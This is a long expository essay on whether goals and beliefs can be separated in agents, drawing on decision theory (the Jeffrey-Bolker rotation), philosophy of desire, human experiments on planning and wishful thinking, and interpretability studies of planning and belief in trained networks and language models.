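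This is also the proposal's main weakness for a household robot. Robots constantly face choices like the one between a certain cup of weak tea and a 90% chance of a good one, though comparing those options may be the wrong question for an architect. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits not knowing exactly what a world model is, so there is no system to test yet.

A goal-model could still be a channel, because goals and facts can share a format without sharing a mechanism, as they do in planners that accept goal images. One commenter on the post suggests that a goal with internal structure would also be easier to repair after a change of ontology, because the agent could use the relations between the goal's parts to work out what was missing. That seems plausible, but nobody has shown it for a realistic agent.

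### Trading probability for utility

Preferences can take the form of probabilities because expected utility multiplies the two together, and different factors can give equivalent results. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker studied this in the 1960s, and it is now known as the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. Rosas and colleagues write it as follows, where pᵢ and uᵢ are the probability and utility of outcome i, and g is positive for every outcome:

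p′ᵢ = g(uᵢ)pᵢ / Σⱼ g(uⱼ)pⱼ, u′ᵢ = uᵢ / g(uᵢ)

Suppose the robot needs hot water. It can use an old kettle, which boils the water (utility 1) with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it lukewarm (utility 0), or a flask of fairly hot water, which has a certain utility of 0.5. Let g(u) = 1 + u. For the kettle, boiling gets a weight of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and lukewarm gets 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the new probability of boiling is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.889. The new utility of boiling is 1/2.

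| | Original agent | Rotated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the kettle boils | 0.8 | 0.889 |
| Utility of boiling water | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the flask | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Expected value of A, the kettle | 0.8 | 0.444 |
| Expected value of B, the flask | 0.5 | 0.333 |

Both agents choose the kettle. They will agree on every other choice too, because an option with expected value x for the original agent has value x/(1 + x) for the rotated one, which increases with x.

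This version of g works only if every utility is above −1, since otherwise some probabilities would become zero or negative. In the 2018 forum post *probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski explains that the division between probability and utility is unique only if utilities have no limit in either direction.

The rotated beliefs can treat a choice as evidence about something unconnected with it. In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between two paths and is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the right path is worth 0.5 and the left path −0.5. Going left is better on average. After a rotation of 30 degrees, in a geometric version of the formula, the traveller still goes left, but she now assigns a probability of about 75% to being in Right World if she goes left. The trader model lost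 money by making a similar mistake, but here the altered utilities compensate exactly for it.

Mixed probabilities have practical uses. One commenter points out that financial analysts price derivatives with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which differ from the actual probabilities but make calculation easier. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to agents that refine their values as well as their factual beliefs, and proves a theorem on the benefits of refining values that parallels the one on the benefits of gathering information.

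### Why equal choices don't make equal agents

The rotation proves that recovering an agent's goals from its behaviour requires extra assumptions. Some readers of Demski's post doubt that the rotation proves anything deeper. One prefers the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived probabilities from rules for consistent belief and introduced utility afterwards. Learning also breaks the symmetry, because an agent that adjusts its probabilities to match how often the kettle boils will arrive at 0.8, not 0.889.

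Two agents that make the same choices may respond differently to the same edit. Suppose the owner now wants lukewarm water for a baby's bottle. Lukewarm water has a utility of 1, boiling water has 0, and the flask, which will take a long time to cool, has 0.15. If an engineer gives these utilities to the original agent, it calculates an expected utility of 0.2 for the kettle and correctly chooses it. If she gives them to the rotated agent, it calculates only 0.111 for the kettle and chooses the flask, because its probabilities still depend partly on the old goal. The rotated agent's goal is therefore not a channel: to make the agent choose correctly with the same g, she would have to rotate the new utilities and also raise its probability of lukewarm water from 0.111 to 0.333, even though the kettle works just as it did before.

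Correcting the rotated agent's beliefs can also make its choices worse. Suppose the goal is the original one, but the flask is worth 0.72. The kettle is still the better choice, and both agents choose it, the rotated one by 0.444 to 0.419. An engineer then sees from the records that the kettle boils 80% of the time and corrects the rotated agent's forecast from 0.889 to 0.8. The kettle's value falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent switches to the flask.

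An engineer who knows g can avoid both mistakes by undoing the rotation, making the edit and reapplying the rotation. A designer who mixed goals and facts on purpose could supply the formula for g, but if a network had learned the mixture in training, the engineer would not be given one.

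## How people combine belief, desire and prediction when deciding what to do

Both sides of the argument over separation cite humans as evidence. BDI programs follow a philosophical account in which people keep beliefs, desires and intentions apart, while active inference began as a theory of how the brain works using predictions alone. Engineers have less reason to separate goals from facts in a machine if people decide well while mixing them, and more reason if mixing them leads people into mistakes.

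### Whether a belief alone can move someone to act

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A woman may believe that pressing a switch will boil the water, but she won't press it unless she also wants hot water. Philosophers who follow Hume hold that every intentional action needs both a desire for some outcome and a belief about how to achieve it.

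Michael Smith argued in 1987 that a person moved by a reason must have a desire. In his argument, being moved by a reason involves having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to match. Such a state is a desire. The last step relies on the metaphor of direction of fit, so anyone who doubts the metaphor can doubt the argument. Sobel and Copp criticise Smith's test for telling beliefs from desires.

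Moral cases are harder for Hume's followers to explain. Suppose a commuter sees a stranger collapse, thinks "he needs help" and goes to him without first considering whether she wants to help. Thomas Nagel accepted in 1970 that such a person wants to help, but argued that her belief may have produced the desire. John McDowell argued in 1978 that a kind person's view of the situation can be enough to move her to act. In 1986 J. E. J. Altham called such a state a "besire", because it represents the world as a belief does and moves the person as a desire does.

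Hume's followers reply that a person can have the belief without the desire. A commuter with severe depression might still firmly believe that the stranger needs help, yet stay in her seat. A defender of besires, single states that are both belief and desire, can answer that depression has changed how she sees him. But if every loss of motivation counts as a change of view, no observation could show that someone had kept the belief and lost the desire.

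David Lewis used decision theory against the idea in papers of 1988 and 1996. Suppose the strength of the commuter's desire to help is the same thing as her confidence that helping would be good. Write A for "I help" and G for "helping would be good":

V(A) = P(G)

V(A) is the average value of the ways that helping might turn out, weighted by their probabilities given that she helps. Suppose she gives A (that she helps) a probability of 0.5 and G (that helping would be good) a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. Her desire to help then has a strength of 0.6. If she learns that at least one of A and G is true, she can rule out only the case in which she doesn't help and helping wouldn't be good, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Her confidence in G therefore rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. But she has learned nothing about what will happen if she helps, so V(A) stays at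 0.6. Her belief that helping would be good has changed while her desire to help hasn't, so they can't be the same state.

The information in this example is contrived, but if her belief and desire are the same state, they should agree whatever she learns. Huw Price suggested a repair in 1989, which is to match her desire to P(G | A), her confidence that helping would be good given that she helps. That value is 0.6 both before and after she learns the information. Lewis's argument therefore rules out the simplest kind of besire but not Price's version.

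### Intention as a kind of belief

Some philosophers give belief a role after a person has decided what to do. Gilbert Harman argued in 1976 that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. J. David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), describes an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation. On his account, people want to understand what they are doing, so someone who expects to make tea has a motive to make it, because doing anything else would puzzle her.

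The theory that intending to do something involves believing you will do it explains why "I'm going to make tea, but I won't make any" sounds like a contradiction. It also explains why a person's intentions have to be consistent with one another, since her beliefs do too. Donald Davidson gave the standard counterexample in 1978. A man writing through a stack of carbon paper presses hard, intending to make ten copies, without believing that the tenth will be legible. Bratman, whose account of intention lies behind BDI programs, gives the example of intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he may cycle past it on "automatic pilot". A defender of the theory can still say that an intention is partly a weaker belief, for instance that one will at least try, but that belief no longer predicts what will happen.

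Even if an intention were a full belief about what one will do, it would respond to evidence unusually. If a woman who intends to make tea finds that she has put coffee in the mug, she replaces the coffee instead of giving up the belief that she will make tea, just as Anscombe's shopper changes what is in his basket to match his list. A program that stored intentions as beliefs would have to protect them from contrary evidence, as active inference agents have to protect their preferred observations.

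### Whether a predictive brain needs desires

Some supporters of predictive theories think the brain can do without desires. They say a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it won't be hungry later, and therefore predicts that it will press the lever. Yon and colleagues see the appeal of a principle that covers brains, bacteria and birch trees, but doubt that it can explain how animals behave.

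Their main objection concerns the weight that the brain gives to predictions and to evidence. Suppose a man's hand is by his side, 40 centimetres from a mug, and his brain predicts that the hand is at the mug. In a simple version of the theory, he perceives the hand at a weighted average of the two positions, where w is the weight on the prediction:

perceived distance moved = w × 40 + (1 − w) × 0

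If the prediction has a weight of 0.9, he perceives his hand as having moved 36 centimetres before it has moved. If the prediction has a weight of 0.1, he perceives his hand only 4 centimetres from its true position, but the evidence corrects the prediction and the hand stays where it is. The theory therefore works only if people mostly stop registering their own movements until they have finished them. But people adjust a reach when something disturbs it halfway. Yon and colleagues accept that one state could serve as both belief and desire at some levels of the brain, but not at every level.

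They also cite addiction, in which some people expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Separate mechanisms seem to support the expectation and the compulsion. Similarly, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions that they believe will have no effect. A defender of the predictive theory could reply that the addict has two predictions, one about pleasure and one about his own behaviour. Newer models do contain separate predictions about states of the world and about actions. Yon and colleagues would welcome a version that treated these as beliefs and desires, but that would restore the distinction that the theory's supporters set out to remove.

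### Desires as a learned score

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes desires as a learned function that scores thoughts and plans and is stored apart from the world model. An agent might start with no desires and acquire them through a process that updates this function. Suppose a plan has a score of 10 and the agent receives a reward of −5 for carrying it out. The process then lowers the score of whatever the agent was thinking about. This process doesn't use a model of the world, so it relies on rules of thumb and will often raise or lower the score of the wrong thought or plan.

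Byrnes places people's world model mainly in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and much of the scoring in older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the first layer of scoring, several parts of the brain learn to predict a plan's bodily results, such as how likely it is to end in a large meal. In the second, the hypothalamus adds points for a meal when the person is hungry and subtracts them when she is full. Suppose a trip to a restaurant has a 90% chance of ending in a large meal, which is worth 10 points to her when she is hungry and −5 when she is full. The trip scores 9 before lunch and −4.5 after it, although her forecast is 90% both times.

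In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found good evidence in rats that an animal can revise a desire without relearning the facts. The rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, a squirt of intensely salty water would follow, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, although salt that strong had never tasted good to them. The lever's value to the rats had changed at once, even though it still predicted the same salty water.

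In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food and then made them associate the food with sickness. Afterwards, rats with a little training pressed less, while rats with much more training kept pressing. A habit saves the animal from planning, but it builds an old goal into a rule for action, as does the policy in LeCun's architecture that learns to make tea.

The score also depends on the world model, because a person can desire only what she can think of. In Byrnes's account, the brain uses the score to choose among thoughts as well as actions, so a person's desires can influence her world model by affecting what she thinks about and therefore what she learns.

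### Planning with a simplified map

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied how a goal affects the facts that people use. They start from the idea that a planner has limited capacity and should ignore whatever won't improve the plan. A construal c is the set of causes and effects that the planner takes into account. Its value is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

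Here π_c is the best plan according to the simplified map, U is how well that plan works in the real world, and |c| is the number of items on the map.

Suppose a man wants to cross a dark living room to the kettle. The room contains a sofa, a table and a laundry rack, but only the sofa is in his way. If he plans without any of the furniture, he walks into the sofa and needs 18 steps. If he takes the sofa into account, he needs 12. Counting each step as a loss of one point, the maps score as follows:

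| Furniture on the map | Steps needed | Value of the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | −18 |
| Sofa | 12 | −13 |
| Sofa, table and rack | 12 | −15 |

The best map shows only the sofa. It leaves out the table, but that error doesn't affect his route. If he wants to go to the window instead, he may need a map that shows the laundry rack.

In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot to a goal through 12 mazes. Each maze had a different starting point, goal and set of seven obstacles. Afterwards the researchers highlighted each obstacle and asked people how aware of it they had been. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included in its best maps.

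People might also remember an obstacle because the dot passed close to it. Ho and colleagues therefore designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. They showed 78 people pairs of obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The model helped predict which obstacles people remembered. To check that planning was responsible, the researchers had 88 other people look at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and 80 more follow a trail of markers along a route somebody else had chosen. The model still explained part of what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers. In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and the model helped predict which obstacles they looked at and for how long.

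A more flexible version of the model, with its parameters fitted to the data, accounted for 53% of the differences in awareness between obstacles in the first experiment, and 87% of the differences in recall in the specially designed mazes. Ho and colleagues also tested ten other explanations, including distance from the route and several methods of search. The model was one of the two best single predictors on all nine of their measures. Ho and colleagues don't explain how people find a good map, and working out which obstacles matter could take as much effort as planning with all of them.

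Here, a person's goal shaped their representation of the world. Unlike the robot in the hallway, which could remember only one fact, people in the first experiment could see the whole maze. An obstacle they left out of their plan was still on the screen, so they could have added it back to the plan if their goal had changed.

### Wishful thinking

Desires can also change what people think is true. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested this in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, a striped pattern appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and people had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each round, they learned which tilt would bring a one-in-three chance of an electric shock in the next few seconds, whatever they answered. They could earn money for correct answers, so they had a financial reason to report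 what they saw. The researchers varied which tilt carried the risk of a shock, so a general tendency to answer "left" couldn't explain the result.

In the next three experiments people risked losing money instead. The last column shows how much less accurate they were when the pattern in front of them was the dangerous one:

| Task | People | Threat | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
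| Tilt of one pattern | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| Tilt of one pattern | 221 | Losing money | 16.5 |
| Overall tilt of eight patterns | 426 | Losing money | 4.3 |
| Whether more dots are red or blue | 407 | Losing money | 8.5 |

On average, people were right 78.1% of the time about harmless patterns and 69.8% of the time about dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance. In the shock experiment, people also stated how confident they were, with payments that rewarded honesty, and their confidence showed a similar bias. The threat therefore seems to have affected their beliefs as well as their button presses.

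Engelmann and colleagues compare these results with a model in which people choose their beliefs, trading comfort against accuracy. Someone who sees a dangerous pattern starts with a belief p that it is dangerous and shifts it to

p̂ = p − σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how anxious the person is, q is the chance of a shock and Z is how bad the shock would be. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of self-deception, which is greater when the evidence is clear. If p = 0.8, σqZ = 0.3, M = 1 and λ = 1, the belief falls to 0.7. Raising M to 20 should almost remove the bias, because the shift is then 0.3/22, or about 0.01.

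The experiments confirmed that people deceive themselves more when the evidence is ambiguous. But raising the prize from €1 to €20 reduced the bias in the shock experiment by only 1.4 points, which could be chance. Losing £5 instead of 10 pence had no clear effect either. Larger prizes helped only in the dot task, where people could take their time, and only for those who looked harder because of the prize. People don't seem to calculate how much self-deception is worth. They see more accurately when they gather better evidence, which leaves less room for the bias.

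The fifth experiment, with 600 people, may explain why earlier research, most of which studied the hope of winning, had produced mixed results. People again showed wishful thinking when the researchers described the money as a possible loss, but they were somewhat pessimistic when the researchers described it as a possible gain. So desire doesn't always make people more optimistic, and anxiety seems to matter a great deal.

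### Predicting one's own later choices

Yudkowsky (2025) describes a way to get out of bed in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a post about staying calm in the face of danger from AI. A person pictures getting up, puts that picture where the mind keeps its plans, and lets it turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but Yudkowsky treats it as a plan because it controls what the body does. The person doesn't try to believe that getting up is likely. Someone who has got up on time on three of the last ten mornings can use this method and still put her chances near 30%, or higher if it has worked before.

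Velleman might call the same picture a belief that makes itself true. Yudkowsky thinks that description breaks a rule that questions of fact must be kept entirely separate from the consequences of believing an answer. On his view, the brain reused for control some machinery that evolved for prediction, much as the body uses superoxide, a dangerous by-product of metabolism, as a chemical signal. This reuse would be an accident of biology and wouldn't show how minds have to work. Deep Blue, for example, kept prediction and planning separate and beat the world chess champion in 1997.

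One reader of the post agreed about agents with a handful of options, but not about large projects. A writer can't compare every possible blog post, so she has to think about parts, such as whether to include a certain idea, whether to open with a joke, and whether to write for readers like Alice or readers like Bob. To decide between Alice and Bob, she needs to predict whether the post will include the idea. But when she is deciding whether to include it, she has to stop predicting and choose. The reader described constantly switching between predicting and choosing, and thought that other intelligent beings might well do the same.

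Suppose the finished post would have these values:

| | With the idea | Without the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Written for Alice | 10 | 2 |
| Written for Bob | 3 | 6 |

If the writer thinks she has a 30% chance of including the idea, writing for Alice is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and writing for Bob is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.1. She chooses Bob, then leaves the idea out because it doesn't suit him, so predicting that she would probably leave it out helped to cause her to do so. She ends up with 6, when she could have had 10 by writing for Alice and including the idea. The model that imitated winners in Douglas and colleagues' card game made a similar mistake when it chose its first card based on a poor assumption about its later ones. The writer could avoid this by comparing all four combinations of reader and idea. But a post with 20 yes-or-no decisions has more than a million combinations,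 so she has to assume something about most of the decisions while she thinks about the rest.

A second reader added that the same problem affects what to think about first. A programmer should redesign her project's foundations now if she will end up building an ambitious version, but patch what she has if she will settle for a modest one. She has to guess which version she will build before she knows enough to decide, and her early work will influence which one it is. Becoming more intelligent doesn't necessarily help, because her own mind, which she has to predict, becomes more complicated too.

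These replies are convincing about a planner's predictions of its own choices, but they give no reason for its other predictions to depend on its desires. How Alice would react to an idea doesn't depend on whether the writer decides to include it, so a program could store facts about readers in one place and provisional decisions about the post in another. Its planner would revise the decisions repeatedly without changing the facts.

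It can be unclear whether to treat one's own future action as something to decide or something to predict. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would probably never get round to writing the review. Suppose accepting and writing it is worth 10 points, accepting and not writing it is worth −5, and declining is worth 0. If he treats the writing as part of his plan, he should accept. If he treats it as something to predict, he should accept only when the chance that he will write it is above one in three. He should treat it as part of his plan only if deciding now would make him do it later. Otherwise he should predict his own behaviour as he would someone else's.

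### When leaving things out is a mistake

Another writer on the same forum argued in March 2026 that people often let their goals interfere with their picture of the future. Someone who badly wants a certain outcome may refuse to think through futures that lack it. The easiest way to avoid thinking about a painful possibility is to call it unlikely, which leaves her with a false forecast and unprepared for trouble she could have foreseen. The writer recommends imagining the future as impartially as possible and deciding only on the next action, since people will know more when they face later decisions.

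Suppose a traveller's flight has a 10% chance of being cancelled, a cancellation would cost her £500, and insurance that covers the full loss costs £20. The insurance pays out £50 on average, so she should buy it. If she won't think about a cancellation, the insurance looks to her like a waste of £20.

The writer's evidence is mostly personal observation, but experiments provide some support. In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues found that people planning a series of moves tended to stop thinking about any path that started with a large loss, even when later gains would have made it the best choice. Engelmann and colleagues' results also suggest that a threat can distort what people believe about the present.

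Participants in Ho and colleagues' study also left things out, but they did well because the missing facts wouldn't have changed their plans. Ignoring an obstacle in an unused corner of a maze saves effort, whereas ignoring a cancelled flight leaves someone with the wrong plan. Desires can sensibly guide which questions people ask, but they aren't evidence about the answers. The threat of a shock led people to misjudge a pattern even though their answers couldn't prevent the shock, so they gave up money for, at most, a few seconds of comfort.

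Some false beliefs are useful. William James described a climber who has to leap across a gap and is more likely to succeed if he is confident. Suppose his true chance is 60% when he judges it accurately and 80% when he believes it is 95%. The false belief helps him during the leap, but if he also uses it to decide whether to leap or wait for a rope, he will treat a 20% chance of falling as 5%. He would do better to use the 80% figure when deciding and then put the risk out of his mind as he jumps. If he can't keep his confidence out of the decision, he may take leaps he should have refused.

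### People without one fixed goal

Human experience suggests that no single fixed goal directs all of a person's thought from outside, though the advice to keep goals out of forecasts might imply one. Byrnes prefers to talk about desires because words like "goal" and "utility function" suggest something consistent and concerned only with the future. A person can want to start the day early and also want to keep her head on the pillow. She can also keep replaying a song in her head without any purpose.

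A plan may also score well when she thinks of it one way and badly when she thinks of it another way. If someone says that she didn't want to exercise but did it anyway, Byrnes replies that she must have thought about exercise in a way that made it attractive overall. As Byrnes admits, this is close to true by definition, because a desire in this sense is whatever makes a person choose one option over another. A more informative claim is that the updating process works by rules of thumb in a complicated world, so it has no way to make all the scores agree.

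Desires also change over time, and people welcome some changes and dread others. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but a parent would dread gradually ceasing to love their children. All of this is compatible with desires being separate from beliefs, since a score can change every day and still be stored apart from the world model. A robot built this way could have a separate channel for desires, but its owner might inspect that channel without finding any single goal that explained what the robot did.

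## What has been found inside trained networks

Byrnes thinks the human brain keeps beliefs and desires apart. If it does, that separation arose without an engineer designing it, so a network trained as one piece might also develop separate channels for them. Researchers can check by watching what the network does, reading its activations, or editing those activations and seeing what changes.

### Two explanations for every cup of tea

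Suppose a robot makes tea every morning, and everything except tea is worth 0 to it. Its behaviour fits both of these explanations:

1. It values tea at 1 and picks the action with the highest value.
2. It values tea at −1 and picks the action with the lowest value.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The robot could even have no preferences, if its planner produces tea-making whatever the reward. This ambiguity goes beyond the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, because the observer doesn't know whether the agent is trying to pick the best option.

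Watching for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the second explanation takes only a couple more minus signs to write down than the first, and the one without preferences is about as short as any. An explanation that people would accept is probably much longer, since it would have to explain every human bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Yet people often agree about what somebody wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about sensible behaviour that they didn't get from observation.

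An engineer who looks inside the robot has more evidence, but she still needs to know how its planner works. A high number stored for an outcome would be a cost in LeCun's architecture but might be a reward in another robot. She can find out which by raising the number and seeing whether the robot pursues or avoids the outcome.

It can also be unclear from an agent's behaviour whether it is reasoning about beliefs and goals at all. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest similar comparisons for language models, but warn that changing a prompt can change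 what a model believes as well as what it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well an agent's behaviour can be used to predict what it will do in new environments, even assuming that a world model guides it.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

An observer who knows the agent's goals can learn much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent is good enough at reaching many multi-step goals, anyone who can query its policy can recover a world model from it. They assume that:

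- the world has a finite number of states, and its rules don't change;
- every state can be reached from every other;
- the agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and never chooses at random;
- for any goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A flat with breakable mugs already violates the second assumption, since the robot can't return to the state before it broke one.

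The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely the kettle is to boil when the robot presses the switch. She tells the robot that it can succeed either by turning left now and then having the kettle boil on at most k of the next ten presses, or by turning right now and having it boil on more than k. The robot's first turn shows which result it is aiming for. If the true chance is 0.8, the probability of at most seven boils is 32%, and of at most eight is 62%. A perfect agent therefore turns right for every k up to 7 and left from 8 onwards. The change at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

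The error in each estimated probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a true probability of 0.8, the limits are:

| Subgoals in the longest goals | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | Half the best success rate (δ = 0.5) | A tenth of it (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that usually fails must contain accurate information if the guarantee covers long enough goals, but information about rare events can still be missing. If the kettle blows a fuse once in a hundred presses, the limit on the error for a perfect agent with 101 subgoals is 0.014, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent need not contain any information that the kettle ever blows a fuse. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy doesn't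 narrow down the world's probabilities at all.

They also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

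*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tosses a coin for its first turn can achieve half the best success rate without knowing which result is likelier. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. With the same kettle, a perfect agent would aim for seven boils in a row (21%) over one failure (20%), but for one failure over eight boils in a row (17%). Those two choices show that the probability of the kettle boiling is between about 0.80 and 0.81.

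The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the hidden states and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Only the first turn requires any knowledge. After that, the agent can move at random because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalized.

The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but not where the network stores it or whether the network plans with it. Even a lookup table of actions could satisfy the theorem. The theorem assumes the agent receives its goal as a separate input, so it doesn't show whether the goal stays separate from the facts inside the network.

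### A puzzle-solving network that learned to plan

Activations can show more about where a network holds information and how it uses it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The network's designers gave it no world model or planner and trained it on 250 million moves.

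The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so it could do little of the computation itself. These probes did far better than probes given the corresponding square of the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, which gave the network extra time to compute.

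To test whether the routes affected the player's moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels for each of two kinds of edit. Every level had a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction that pointed onto the long route. This table shows how often the player then solved the level by the long route, depending on which of three layers they edited:

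| What the edit changed | Directions from trained probes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's route | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The network therefore uses these representations to choose its moves. They are closest to intentions, since they describe a plan the network has formed. Sokoban always has the same goal, so the experiment can't show whether the network represents its goal separately from the board.

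### A language model's map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for both a map and a goal location inside GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The researchers gave the model grids drawn in text, from 7 to 15 squares wide, in which it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. They then trained a probe to identify what was in a square from the model's activations and the square's coordinates.

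A small neural network used as a probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 76% for one grid size, where a linear probe was right 39% of the time. The small network's best guesses for the positions of the player and the goal were less than two squares off on average. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map in a non-linear way. That conclusion may be too strong, because a linear probe adds the effect of the coordinates to the effect of the activations, so it can't use the activations to decide which of two squares contains the goal. It would have done badly even if the activations had stored the goal's position along a simple direction.

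The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. Probes decoded the map with 75% accuracy before this reasoning and 60% after it, while their accuracy on the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before reasoning, but even then the probe got the first five moves right only 7% of the time. Reasoning seems to replace a rough representation of the grid and route with a clearer one of the next step.

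On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map the probe decoded. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be chance, since there are only four possible moves, but they suggest that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than from not pursuing the goal.

For the most part, this information could be read from the model's activations but not used to change its moves. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the player or the goal was in another place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing the grid's activations at every layer is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't identify a particular representation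 that controls behaviour.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder studied models' beliefs through their answers, without looking at activations. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others calling for a decision. They fitted a single number to each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had left out of the fit.

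For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the best models for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

The payoffs also varied between questions. Suppose a model has to decide whether to test a patient. The researchers might tell it to test if the chance of disease is above one in three, or that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that testing is a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. An agent that maximises expected points should respond to all three the same way. The strongest models nearly did, while weaker ones often accepted a bet only at a higher probability.

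So in capable models, a single belief explains the answers even when the payoffs change. This is good evidence that a model's beliefs can be described separately from its goals, but the study did not read or edit anything inside the models. It avoids the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe partly by assuming that a model is more likely to act the more strongly it believes the relevant fact, which is the kind of assumption they call for.

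The beliefs also depended on the reasoning the model had already written. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. A belief may therefore come partly from a particular conversation and not only from the trained network.

### When a model's actions don't follow its beliefs

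Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, also studied GPT-OSS-20B in a text grid, this time with a key and a locked door. They recorded 3,194 decisions in 200 runs. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state.

Their belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action, according to those beliefs and values, minus the expected value of the action the model took. Suppose the tea robot assigns an 80% probability to the milk being in the fridge and 20% to it being at the neighbour's, and finding milk is worth 10 points. Going to the fridge has an expected value of 8 points and going next door has an expected value of 2, so if the robot goes next door, its gap is 6.

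The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The decoded beliefs also became less precise, and the probe's accuracy on the model's exact position fell from 35% to 13%. Reasoning apparently made the model's actions more consistent with a vaguer belief. However, the inferred values are a weak point, because before reasoning they predicted the model's choice among four moves only 29% of the time. The researchers also fitted different values before and after reasoning, which may account for part of the fall in the gap.

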